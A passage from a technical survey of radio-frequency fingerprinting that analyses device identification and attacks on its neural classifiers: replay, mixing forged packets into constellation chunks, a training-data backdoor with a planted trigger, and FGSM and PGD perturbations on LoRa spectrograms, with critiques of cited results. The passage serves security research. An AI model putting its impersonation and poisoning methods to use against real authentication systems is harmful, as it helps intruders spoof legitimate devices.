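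Warming up is unlikely to be the whole cause, though. In *Shifting Signatures*, Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2025) found that the fingerprint also changes when the transmitter reloads its firmware, which it can do without cooling down. The X310 had several fingerprints that fell into clusters, so a reliable system needs samples from many reloads. In *Beyond Static Signatures*, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2026) found that some of their radios switched between two persistent states after reloads, but that synchronising the transmitter and receiver externally stopped the switching. They attribute the switching to leftover phase and timing errors, not to any change in the hardware.

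This finding makes the restart problem look less fundamental, but it also weakens some of the evidence for fingerprinting. If timing errors can change the features a classifier uses as a fingerprint, differences found in an experiment without restarts may come from the session rather than the hardware. External synchronisation is easy in a laboratory but hardly feasible when the task is to identify an unknown transmitter.

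### Why averaging over tiles may help

Part of the advantage of constellation images may come from the number of samples in each one, because averaging more samples reduces the noise. Suppose noise scatters each sample by about 0.1 around its proper position. The average position is then uncertain by about 0.006 with 256 samples and 0.0003 with 100,000. A hardware offset of 0.002 would be lost in the noise with 256 samples but clear with 100,000. The counts in neighbouring tiles contain the same information as this average, although the network does not compute the average itself.

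Averaging cannot remove a change that affects every sample alike, such as a new phase error after a restart. Training on several restarts probably handles such changes. If a radio had two equally likely states and each restart chose one at random, training on one run would miss the test run's state half the time, and training on five would miss it about 3% of the time. This fits the improvement AlHazbi and colleagues saw as they added runs. Adding runs did not help in the same way with raw samples, which suggests that the network needs both averaged input and training data from several restarts.

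### Fusing two spectrograms

Work on spectrograms has concentrated on the radio path and on noise. Ma and colleagues (2026) made two channel-independent spectrograms from each LoRa packet, one with a window of 64 samples for finer timing and one with 128 for finer frequency detail. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. Standard versions use square patches. Here each patch is a strip two columns wide that covers all the frequencies, so it describes one short moment of the signal. Each spectrogram goes through its own transformer, which produces 1,024 features. The system joins the two lists, and a final layer turns the 2,048 features into scores for ten enrolled devices. (A separate branch tries to reject unknown devices.)

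For training, the team recorded 1,000 packets from each device from one metre away and added simulated echoes and noise. They then tested the system with the devices at four fixed locations in a building. It identified every packet correctly when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 40 decibels. Accuracy was 99.1% between 30 and 40 decibels, 91.1% between 20 and 30, and 66.3% between 10 and 20, a range common in practice. Using both windows helped most in noisy conditions. At a simulated 15 decibels, accuracy was about 10% higher than with one window.

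The test used five LoPy4 boards and five Mbed1261 boards, and the classifier rarely mistook one type for the other. At the noisiest location, it mostly confused boards of the same type. An impostor using the same type of board as its target would presumably start with an advantage.

Systems that use raw signal samples instead of images can also cope with new surroundings. In *Physics-Informed Structure Anchoring With Capture-Aware Prototype Calibration for Cross-Environment RF Fingerprinting*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) used raw samples from four receiving antennas to identify ten WiFi transmitters. In environments absent from the training data, their system reached an average F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, of 0.93. The system adjusted its decisions using a batch of unlabelled signals from the new environment, and the test supplied equal numbers of signals from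 each transmitter, which a system in service could not count on.

### Few devices, one receiver

High accuracy on six or ten devices is weak evidence that a classifier will work in a large deployment, because the number of pairs it could confuse grows much faster than the number of devices. Six transmitters form 15 pairs, 66 form 2,145, and a network of a thousand sensors would form almost half a million. In a doctoral thesis that analyses more than 40 recent studies, Quadar finds that systems with over 95% accuracy in the laboratory lose 20 to 70% under realistic conditions and scale poorly beyond 20 to 30 devices.

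AlHazbi and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues (2026), used a single receiver, so their results do not establish whether a trained classifier would still work if that receiver were replaced, or whether two base stations could share a classifier. Ma and colleagues (2025), however, tested Siamese training with six receivers of three types. AlHazbi and colleagues also restarted the transmitter and the receiver together, so it is unclear which of the two caused the change. Huso, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2025) found in *Frequency Matters* that image-based identification degraded significantly when the carrier frequency differed between training and testing, which is a problem for any device that hops between channels.

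### Unstable devices and loose profiles

*On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a fingerprint by its uniqueness, stability, distinguishability and unforgeability. Tests without an attacker can assess at most the first three, but instability can also make a fingerprint easier to forge.

The more a device's samples vary, the looser its profile has to be, and the less precisely a forger has to imitate it. For the autoencoder in *PAST-AI*, an error threshold of 0.6 would accept all the genuine data from satellite 25 and reject nearly everything else. If a less steady satellite's genuine signals produced errors of up to 0.9, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.9 to avoid rejecting them, and some signals from other transmitters would then pass too.

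Something similar should happen in a closed-set classifier, although it has no threshold. The network learns to assign all of a device's training images to that device, however much they differ. Cross-entropy penalises it for assigning another enrolled device's images to that device, but not for assigning it the region between two of its states, where there are no training images. A forged image in this region would probably be assigned to the device, even if the real device never produces anything like it.

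A low hit rate can have causes other than a loose profile. The satellite with the lowest hit rate in *QUASAR*, 0.25, had the steadiest waveform of the three illustrated in the paper, and Sammartino and colleagues suspect that its fingerprint was faint. A classifier can also be accurate even if its profiles are loose. Training on many restarts made the images of AlHazbi and colleagues more reliable, but it also made the network accept a wider range of images for each radio.

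## Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can tamper with a fingerprinting system before it enters service, while signals travel to the receiver, or inside the computer that processes them. Most published attacks involve calculating a perturbation or generating a false image, but an attacker can replay a recording, mix packets into a chunk or corrupt the training data without doing either.

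### From enrolment to decision

At enrolment, the operator records every legitimate transmitter, labels the recordings and trains the classifier. Anyone who can change the recordings or the labels can influence every later decision. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers now routinely rely on cloud storage, public datasets and pre-trained networks, any of which an outsider may have altered. Image-based systems usually start from a pre-trained network, which exposes them to this risk.

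Once the system is running, the radio channel is open to anyone with a transmitter. An attacker can record legitimate packets, send new ones or transmit on top of another device's signal. The attacker cannot transmit an image directly, because the signal passes through the attacker's own amplifier and mixer, the radio path and the victim's receiver before software converts it into pixels.

The receiver's gain control and phase tracking then undo some of the attacker's changes to the signal. The receiver may also discard signals that do not follow the protocol. The software in *PAST-AI*, for example, kept only samples from packets with a valid Iridium preamble, so an impostor would have to send well-formed packets.

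An attacker can exploit image conversion by radio or through the computer that performs it. A constellation image combines samples from many packets, some of which may come from another transmitter, and dividing the image into tiles gives a forger a half-tile margin of error. An intruder who controls the computer can bypass the radio and send the classifier a finished image.

The more an attacker knows about the classifier, the easier it is to attack. Its architecture and initial weights are often public, and anyone who sends it a signal may be able to see its output. The last weak point is the decision. Feng and Sehatbakhsh's general model of fingerprinting includes an optional, separate detector for adversaries, placed before or after the classifier. Without a detector, a closed-set classifier labels every intruder as an enrolled device, so the attacker only has to find out which device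 that is.

### Goals, knowledge, access and delivery

Attacks differ first in their goal. In denial of identification, the attacker wants the system to misidentify legitimate devices in any way. In impersonation, the attacker wants to pass as an enrolled device, often a particular one. In concealment, the classifier's operator is the adversary, and a transmitter's owner alters its signal to prevent the classifier from tracking it.

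The second difference is what the attacker knows. Albousayri and Hamdaoui use "white box" for full access to a model's parameters, gradients and output scores, "black box" for access to the scores alone, and "grey box" for partial knowledge. Other researchers use these terms differently. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) call their attack white-box but describe the attacker's knowledge as partial, although it includes the classifier's structure and parameters. They also cite a black-box attack by Karunaratne and colleagues in which the attacker learned from yes-or-no feedback, which provides less information than scores.

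These labels come from computer vision and leave out the receiver. Albousayri and Hamdaoui therefore add three levels of access:

- Full access: the attacker has both the victim's receiver and its classifier.
- Limited access: the attacker controls the receiver but not the classifier, and uses recordings from that receiver to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's classifier.
- No access: the attacker has neither, and trains the surrogate on recordings from a different receiver in a different place.

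Even an attacker with "no access" must collect enough signals from the enrolled devices to train a model, and must know which device sent each one. Unencrypted addresses in the packet headers would identify the devices.

The scheme also lacks a category for an attacker who has the classifier but not the receiver, which is the situation Xu and colleagues study. Their attacker works with a colluder, a second receiver that runs the victim's classifier at another location and reports how convincing each forgery is. Their simulation leaves out the distortions a receiver introduces, so using a different receiver does not put the attacker at a disadvantage.

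Finally, attacks differ in how they are delivered. Researchers can give altered data straight to the classifier (direct injection) or transmit a signal for the victim's receiver to process (an over-the-air attack). The attacker a paper describes may not match the delivery method it tests. Papangelo and colleagues assume an attacker who transmits by radio, knows the model and can cancel the effects of the channel, which they concede is hardly achievable in practice. In their experiment, however, they recorded legitimate signals over a cable, altered or generated images in software and gave these directly to the classifier.

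The table places the main attacks by outsiders on these axes. The first row is based on Xu and colleagues' summary of an attack by Ma and colleagues.

| Study | Goal | Classifier input | Knowledge and access | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, white-box attack | Denial | Channel-independent spectrogram | Model and its parameters known | Direct injection |
| Papangelo and colleagues, altered images | Denial | Constellation image | Model known; images from the victim's receiver | Direct injection |
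| Papangelo and colleagues, generated images | Impersonation of a chosen device | Constellation image | Model known; images from the victim's receiver | Direct injection |
| Zhao and colleagues | Impersonation of a chosen device | Raw samples; spectrogram | Model unknown; can alter a tenth of the training data | Direct injection |
| Xu and colleagues | Impersonation of a chosen device | Power spectrum | Classifier known; different receiver | Simulated radio channel |
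| Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* | Impersonation of any device | Raw samples | No access, no surrogate | Over the air for imitation; unclear for replay |
| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | Impersonation of a chosen device | Several signal representations | No access; surrogate for one variant | Direct injection and over the air |

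The attacks on constellation images, and those by Ma and Zhao and their colleagues on spectrograms, all fed adversarial images directly to the classifier. They show that the networks are sensitive to such inputs, but not that a transmitter could produce them.

### Measuring success and size

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the result the attacker wants. If f is the classifier, x′ an attacked input, y the true device and t the chosen one, then for n inputs

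untargeted success rate = (number of inputs with f(x′) ≠ y) / n

targeted success rate = (number of inputs with f(x′) = t) / n

The error rate under attack needs a baseline, because classifiers also make mistakes without an attack. Suppose a classifier identifies 82 of 100 clean images correctly and only 40 after an attack. Its error rate is now 60%, but 18 of those errors may have been there already. Among the images it originally classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 42 of 82, or 51%. For an intruder who will accept any enrolled identity, the baseline in a closed-set system is 100%, because the system assigns an enrolled identity to every signal.

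Researchers usually report the size of a perturbation as the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which compares its power with that of the signal. For a signal s and a perturbation δ,

PSR = 10 log₁₀( Σ|δₙ|² / Σ|sₙ|² ) decibels

Power grows with the square of amplitude, so a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) in decibels corresponds to an amplitude ratio of 10^(PSR/20). At −30 decibels, the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power and about 3% of its amplitude. At −54 decibels, it has about four millionths of the power and 0.2% of the amplitude. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels has 10% of the signal's amplitude. A perturbation can do more harm than noise even when it is much weaker.

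A PSR means little unless the domain is known. If every pixel in a spectrogram has a value of 40 decibels and an attack raises each to 41, the change in the image is 2.5% of the pixel value, a PSR of −32 decibels. The transmitter would have to increase the signal's amplitude by 12% to produce the same change by radio, a PSR of about −18 decibels. A different reference level for the decibel scale would change the PSR in the image but not in the radio signal. Two studies that both report −30 decibels may therefore describe attacks of very different strength.

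Neither measure accounts for damage to the message. Albousayri and Hamdaoui criticise earlier work for reporting success rates without bit error rates, since an impostor gains little if no receiver can decode its packets.

### Replay and simple imitation

Replay is the simplest attack. Ignoring noise, the victim receives

y = R_V( h₂ ∗ F_A( R_A( h₁ ∗ Fₖ(x) ) ) )

Here Fₖ(x) is the signal as device k transmitted it. It travels over the path h₁ to the attacker's receiver, R_A. The attacker's transmitter, F_A, then sends it over a second path, h₂, to the victim's receiver, R_V. The recording contains the fingerprint of device k, but three further distortions obscure it. Researchers have generally considered replay ineffective for this reason.

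Among these distortions, frequency error cancels if the attacker's receiver and transmitter share one reference oscillator. If the target transmits 300 hertz too high and the attacker's oscillator runs 100 hertz too high, the recording has an offset of 200 hertz, and retransmission adds the missing 100. I/Q imbalance and DC offset do not cancel this way. Replay therefore copies frequency offset better than it copies the impairments that a constellation image retains. The receiver's phase tracking removes most of the frequency offset before the image is made.

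Cao and colleagues tested how much protection the extra distortions give. They used six software-defined radios of the same model in a laboratory. Four were legitimate transmitters, one was the receiver, and one was the attacker, placed about two metres from the receiver. No transmitter had a direct line of sight to a receiver. The classifier was a convolutional network that took 256 raw samples at a time and chose among the four transmitters.

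Cao and colleagues first trained the classifier on WiFi frames with random contents, where it reached an accuracy of 99.95%. Two hours later, with the transmitters in a different location, accuracy dropped sharply. This kind of change in conditions between training and use is called a domain shift. The errors were consistent, with the classifier mistaking device 4 for device 3 in 98.71% of cases. Cao and colleagues note similar patterns in several earlier studies.

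A likely reason is that a domain shift affects all of a device's signals in much the same way. The network divides the space of possible inputs into one region per device, so when a device's signals shift together, most land in the same neighbouring region. Earlier researchers blamed the confusion between devices on similar radio channels. Cao and colleagues found that the correlation between the channels was well below 0.5, so they attribute the confusion to the network's failure to generalise.

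An intruder benefits when the classifier consistently mistakes its radio for the same enrolled device. An authentication system checks whether the classifier's prediction matches the address in the packet, so an attacker whose radio is always identified as device 3 only has to claim device 3's address. If the prediction changed each time, it would rarely match the claimed address. With four enrolled devices, the attacker can find the right address by trying each one at most a few times.

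Cao and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.96% for replay, but this figure is difficult to interpret. The attack was untargeted and the classifier could not reject a signal, so it assigned every signal an enrolled identity. The paper also reports the classifier's results on signals recorded by the attacker's receiver. The test therefore seems to have left out the attacker's transmitter and the second radio path, which are what should make replay difficult.

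The test of simple imitation is more convincing. The attacker transmitted WiFi frames in the same format from its own radio, without trying to copy anyone's hardware. When all devices, including the attacker's, sent the same fixed frame, the classifier identified the attacker as device 4 in 98.06% of cases. With random frames, it identified the attacker as device 3 in 48.03% of cases, device 4 in 37.68% and device 1 in 13.8%. The classifier had evidently learned the pattern of the frame and features of the receiver's surroundings as well as the hardware.

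Cao and colleagues then added a softmax threshold of 0.95 to reject unknown devices. The classifier rejected 21.19% of the attacker's frames in one condition and 5.13% in the other, but the paper's text and table disagree about which rate belongs to random frames and which to fixed frames. The text gives the higher rate to random frames, and it must be right. Device 3 accounted for 52.4% of the random frames that passed. If only 5.13% had been rejected, that would be 49.7% of all random frames, more than the 48.03% assigned to device 3 before the threshold was added. The lower rate therefore applies to fixed frames, about 94% of which still passed as device 4. The threshold did not stop them because the network misclassified them with high confidence.

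These results come from one attacking radio in one position, and they use raw samples rather than images. A constellation image does not record the order of the samples, so a network trained on such images could not learn a frame's pattern in the same way. It could still learn the effects of the room and the receiver.

### Mixing samples into a chunk

A constellation image needs many samples, and the system assigns one device identity to all of them. An attacker can exploit this by sending a few packets while the legitimate device supplies the rest of the samples. The identity is then correct for most of the samples, and the receiver accepts the forged packets along with the genuine ones.

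According to AlHazbi and colleagues, an attacker who injects fewer than N/2 samples, where N is the number of samples per image, is likely to escape detection. They attribute this limit to experiments in the 2023 journal version of *PAST-AI* and apply it to their own system, where N = 100,000, without testing it. The 2020 preprint does not contain the limit. The journal abstract makes the weaker claim that the need for many samples on a slow satellite link might prevent the detection of spoofing under certain settings.

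With N = 100,000, the attacker can inject up to 49,999 samples, just under half of the chunk. AlHazbi and colleagues transmitted 256-byte messages and kept one sample per bit, so each message takes up 2,048 samples, leaving aside any headers. The attacker could therefore inject 24 complete messages. In *PAST-AI*, an image has 10,000 samples and a satellite message has 136 symbols. If each symbol yields one sample, the attacker could inject 36 forged messages under the same limit.

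The reason for a limit near one half becomes clear from the histogram. If a share α of the samples comes from the attacker, the expected count in each tile is

c = (1 − α) · c_victim + α · c_attacker

Any average computed from the image shifts in the same proportion. Suppose the victim's samples centre on 1.000, the attacker's centre on 1.010, and the classifier picks the enrolled device with the nearest centre. With 30,000 injected samples, α is 0.3 and the mixture centres on 1.003. If the only other enrolled device is also centred on 1.010, the boundary between it and the victim is at 1.005, which the mixture reaches at 50,000 injected samples.

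The limit depends on where the other enrolled devices' centres lie. With a third device at 1.004, the nearest boundary is at 1.002, and injecting more than 20,000 samples changes the classifier's answer. If the remaining devices all have centres below 1.000, the attacker could replace the entire chunk and still pass as the victim. A real network uses many features and has curved boundaries, so N/2 is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a universal threshold.

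A test designed to detect mixtures could do so better than a classifier designed to identify a device. With noise of about 0.1 per sample, averaging the whole chunk would reveal even a shift of 0.001, which only 10,000 injected samples would cause. In practice, the operator would have to tolerate larger shifts, because a device's fingerprint can change after a restart.

Mixing also has practical limits. The victim must be transmitting during the same chunk, and the attacker's packets must fit between the genuine ones without colliding with them. AlHazbi and colleagues add that attackers had so far been able to inject only complete packets, because no available hardware could alter the samples of a legitimate transmission in real time. They consider fingerprinting suitable mainly for fast links such as WiFi, since slower links give an attacker more time to find gaps. At 1,000 samples per second,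 a chunk of 100,000 samples lasts 100 seconds. On slow links, they recommend fingerprinting only as an addition to cryptography. Making each spectrogram from a single packet prevents mixing.

### A backdoor in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives an answer t chosen by the attacker. If f is a clean classifier and f_b is one with a backdoor, the attacker wants f_b(x) = f(x) for any ordinary input x, and f_b(x_b) = t for any input x_b with the trigger.

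Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some of the stored training examples but cannot control the training or see the model's gradients. In their experiments, the attacker altered one example in ten. That is a large share to alter if a security system's operator records its own devices, but it is less implausible if the data come from a public collection.

The attacker uses the accessible examples to train a small surrogate classifier. Each example contains 256 I/Q samples, divided into eight blocks of 32. Using LIME, an existing method for explaining a model's decisions, the attacker sets random blocks to zero and observes how the surrogate's output changes. This identifies the block that matters most for recognising the target device. The attacker then puts the trigger in that block. The trigger's values are the average of the features that an autoencoder extracts from the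 target's examples. The altered examples carry the target's label, so the victim's network learns to associate the trigger with the target.

On four WiFi datasets, a spectrogram classifier trained on the altered data assigned between 93% and almost 100% of inputs with the trigger to the target. Its accuracy on clean inputs changed by less than one percentage point, so an operator who tested only clean signals would have missed the backdoor. The backdoor was more noticeable in one case with raw samples, where a convolutional network's accuracy on clean samples from the *ORACLE* dataset fell from 94% to 88%.

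Careful trigger design seems to have mattered little for success on spectrograms. Random noise and a crude, conspicuous change to the first eight samples worked in 91% to 99.9% of cases on the same datasets. The designed trigger's main advantage was being smaller and harder to detect. On a LoRa dataset, all the triggers were less effective once the samples were converted into spectrograms. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later extended the study to domain shifts.

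In these experiments, software inserted the trigger into the recorded training and test samples. An attacker using a radio would have to transmit the trigger so that it arrived in the right block after synchronisation, without the channel distorting its shape.

Zhao and colleagues did not test constellation images, and their trigger would probably not work on them. The trigger occupies an eighth of a 256-sample input but would make up only 0.03% of a 100,000-sample chunk, and the image would not preserve its position. A backdoor for constellation images would have to change the distribution of samples, for instance by adding a small cluster where legitimate signals never fall. The cluster could not be too far out, because some systems discard the outermost samples before making the image.

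## Perturbations computed for a single spectrogram

An attacker who cannot alter the training data can still attack the trained classifier. Two standard methods from computer vision use the classifier's gradient to calculate a perturbation for a single input. Ma and colleagues tested both on LoRa spectrograms in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. Perturbations too small to see made the classifier misidentify most packets, but they were added to the processed image rather than to a radio signal.

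### The fast gradient sign method

Attacking a network takes nearly the same calculation as training it, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, L.

Let x be the image, y the true device and g the gradient, which lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the n pixels. For a small perturbation v, the loss is approximately

L(x + v, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ

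Suppose the attacker wants no pixel to change by more than ε. Each term in the sum involves only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The term gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The altered image is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is another way of writing g. The loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Earlier attacks had relied on costly optimisation, whereas FGSM computes the gradient only once. It suits any input whose gradient the attacker can calculate, including the pixels of a constellation image, on which Papangelo and colleagues report a test under the same name. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen device t instead:

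x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

High confidence does not protect a classifier from this method. If the classifier gives the true device a probability of 0.9999, the derivatives become very small, but FGSM uses only their signs. Small derivatives make the attack fail only if the computer rounds them to exactly zero.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the direction of a perturbation matters so much. Suppose it distinguishes two devices using an image of 10,000 pixels whose typical value is 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the products, and predicts device A if the total is positive. For one image from device A, the total is +50.

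The attacker now lowers every pixel whose weight is +1 by 0.01 and raises every pixel whose weight is −1 by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.01. Together they lower it by 100, to −50, so the classifier chooses device B.

Random noise of the same power also changes every pixel by 0.01, but up or down at random. Most of these changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. It stays close to 50, and the answer does not change. Both perturbations have a PSR of −40 decibels. For noise to change the answer one time in six, it would have to alter each pixel by about 0.5, which takes 2,500 times the power.

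In this example, aligned changes move the total √n times as far as random ones of equal power. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers in general are about √n times more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations. The spectrogram settings of Shen and colleagues give 256 × 62 = 15,872 pixels, so the factor would be about 126, or 42 decibels. FGSM gains less if the classifier relies on only a few pixels, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

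Researchers disagree about how well the example describes neural networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison with random noise to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on how sharply the boundary between two classes curves. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the network's output bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear all the way from the clean image to the altered one. FGSM can still succeed because it only requires most of the gradient's signs to stay correct along the way.

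### Projected gradient descent

If the signs do change along the way, an attacker can do better by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard test of a network's robustness. With a step size of α, the untargeted form is

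x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

and the targeted form is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, t)) )

The Clip function is the projection, which resets any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε to the nearest value in the permitted range.

For example, a pixel might have a value of 10, with a limit ε of 0.1 and a step of 0.04. If its derivative stays positive for three steps, the value rises to 10.04, then 10.08, and then 10.12, which the projection reduces to 10.10. If the derivative then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 10.06. FGSM takes only one step, of size ε, so it would leave the pixel at 10.10.

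PGD can find a different perturbation from each starting point, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. Because the final losses were all similar, they conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find a much better perturbation, although they could not rule out rare exceptions.

### Ten LoRa transmitters and three networks

Ma and colleagues recorded ten LoRa devices (five LoPy4 boards and five Dragino SX1276 shields) with one USRP N210 software-defined radio. The devices transmitted from two metres away in an office, with a clear line of sight. For training, the team collected 36,000 packets from each device over four days. They converted each packet's preamble into a channel-independent spectrogram.

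They trained three classifiers on these images: a convolutional network with five convolutional layers, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network. The last two are recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. The GRU has a simpler form of memory than the LSTM. Without an attack, all three classifiers identified more than 92% of packets correctly on each test day.

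The attacker in this experiment had the victim's data and the trained network. The software calculated a separate perturbation for each test packet and added it to that packet's finished spectrogram just before classification. Ma and colleagues chose this direct injection to represent the worst case.

The paper's printed version of PGD appears to contain two mistakes: it computes the gradient at the clean image in every step, and it limits the total change to the step size α instead of ε. Followed literally, these steps would produce a perturbation that stops changing after the first step and matches that of FGSM with a limit of α. The experiments probably followed the standard method, because the team used the implementations in CleverHans, a public software library for testing networks against such attacks, and PGD and FGSM gave different results.

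### Causing errors and choosing the identity

At a PSR of −54 decibels, where the perturbation's amplitude is about 0.2% of the image's, FGSM caused the convolutional network to misidentify 87.2% of packets, and PGD caused it to misidentify 96.2%. Random noise of equal power had almost no effect, as expected from the linear example. Both recurrent networks misidentified nearly all packets when attacked at −40 decibels.

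The team had run a smaller experiment two years earlier, reported in *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They used the same types of device and receiver, but trained a convolutional network with three convolutional layers on 900 packets per device. The table compares the two convolutional networks.

| | Ma and colleagues, 2023 | Ma and colleagues, 2025 |
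|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| FGSM, any wrong identity | 92.7% at −40 dB | 87.2% at −54 dB |
| PGD, any wrong identity | 94.6% at −40 dB | 96.2% at −54 dB |
| Accuracy under untargeted PGD | 1.4% at −35 dB | 5.2% at −30 dB |
| PGD, identified as device 7, −30 dB | 36.1% | 21.3% |
| PGD, identified as device 7, −25 dB | 93.2% | 71.6% |
| PGD, identified as device 7, −5 dB | Not reported | About 98.9% |

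Two PGD results from 2025 are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues state that success increased with PSR for every attack, and they report that PGD succeeded on 96.2% of packets at −54 decibels. But their accuracy of 5.2% at −30 decibels, where the perturbation had about 250 times the power, means that PGD succeeded on only 94.8%. The two rates should be directly comparable, because the success rate counts every wrong identity. A different selection of test packets could explain the gap of 1.4 percentage points, but the team does not comment on it. The 2023 results are in the expected order, with 94.6% success at −40 decibels and 98.6% at −35.

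Forcing a specific wrong identity took far more power than causing any error. An untargeted attack only has to push an image across the nearest boundary between two devices, while a targeted one has to reach a particular device's region, which may be much further away. In 2025, PGD needed a PSR of −25 decibels to get 71.6% of packets identified as device 7. That is about 800 times the power of the untargeted attack at −54 decibels, which succeeded more often. At −5 decibels, nearly every packet received the chosen identity, but the perturbation had over half the amplitude of the image.

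The weaker targeted results also overstate the attack's success, because device 7 was one of the ten devices tested. If each device supplied a tenth of the packets, a perfect classifier would identify 10% of them as device 7 without any attack. Assuming that device 7's own packets were still identified correctly, the attack succeeded on only about 13% of the other devices' packets at −30 decibels, and on about 68% at −25 decibels.

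Ma and colleagues picked device 7 arbitrarily, then repeated the test at −5 decibels with each device as the target. The attack worked for most combinations of device and target, though not equally well. With device 3 as the target, for example, the convolutional network assigned it 85% of device 1's packets, below the 98.9% for device 7.

In the two studies, the outcome also depended heavily on the particular network. The later convolutional network failed under untargeted perturbations with about a twenty-fifth of the power that the earlier one needed, yet it resisted targeted ones better. The GRU design was the same in both studies, but at −40 decibels FGSM succeeded on almost all packets in 2025 and on only 39.6% in a 2023 test with a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels. Training data, signal quality or image scaling could have caused the difference, so these figures describe particular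 trained networks better than they describe LoRa fingerprinting in general.

Ma and colleagues also found in 2023 that attacks succeeded more often when the signal was noisier. At a PSR of −40 decibels, the success rate of PGD against the GRU network rose from 42.2% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels to 91.3% at 20 decibels. They suggest that an attacker could wait for poor reception. However, their success-rate formula compares the identity assigned to the clean image with the one assigned after both noise and perturbation are added, so errors that the noise alone would have caused count as successful attacks.

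### What the PSR measures

Ma and colleagues calculated the PSR in these experiments from the channel-independent spectrogram, whose pixels are differences in decibels between neighbouring columns of the ordinary spectrogram. The "signal power" is the average squared pixel value, and the "perturbation power" is the average squared change to a pixel. The PSR is therefore not a ratio of transmitted powers, and converting either quantity to watts would require knowing which waveform would produce the altered image.

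Adding a fixed number of decibels to a pixel multiplies the signal strength it represents by a fixed factor. A perturbation added to the image therefore acts like a filter on the victim's signal. A second transmitter cannot apply such a filter, because its wave adds to the victim's before the software takes the logarithm.

The result of that addition depends on phase. Suppose the attacker's wave has 12% of the victim's amplitude at a given frequency and moment. The corresponding pixel in an ordinary spectrogram rises by 1 decibel if the waves are in step, falls by 1.1 decibels if they are opposed, and barely changes if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. Ma and colleagues define the added perturbation as the processed form of a radio signal, but processing two signals separately and adding the images does not give the image of the combined signal.

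The division between columns makes the mismatch larger. Suppose a perturbation raises every pixel in a 62-pixel row of a channel-independent spectrogram by 0.1 decibels. Each pixel is the ratio of one column to the column before it, so each column must be raised 0.1 decibels more than the last. These increases add up, and by the end of the row the signal must be raised 6.2 decibels more than in the first column, or about a factor of two in amplitude. If the changes alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 instead, no column has to change by more than 0.1 decibels. Both perturbations have the same PSR in the image, although the first requires a much larger change to the radio signal.

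The power needed to change a pixel also varies across the image. Raising a pixel by 1 decibel takes 12% of the chirp's amplitude where a chirp is strong, but only 12% of the much weaker noise amplitude where there is only noise. Some combinations of pixel changes may have no corresponding waveform. The figure of −54 decibels therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is to changes in its input, not how powerful an attacker's transmitter must be.

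A small change in the waveform can likewise have a different effect in the image. Yuan and Sahay prove, under certain assumptions about where the useful features lie, that perturbations designed to transfer between classifiers barely alter the spectrogram at an eavesdropper's receiver. Their theorem does not cover an attacker who computes the gradient through the spectrogram itself. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* that waveforms derived from altered images may cause synchronisation errors and interference, or exceed what the hardware can transmit.

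Ma and colleagues infer that the attack did little damage to the signal because the clean and altered spectrograms look identical at −30 decibels. This is weak evidence, since nobody transmitted the altered signal or tried to decode it. An intruder who controls the receiver's computer could realistically inject the altered spectrogram directly, but it would be simpler to insert a stored spectrogram of a genuine packet from device 7, the device being impersonated.

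### Timing and queries

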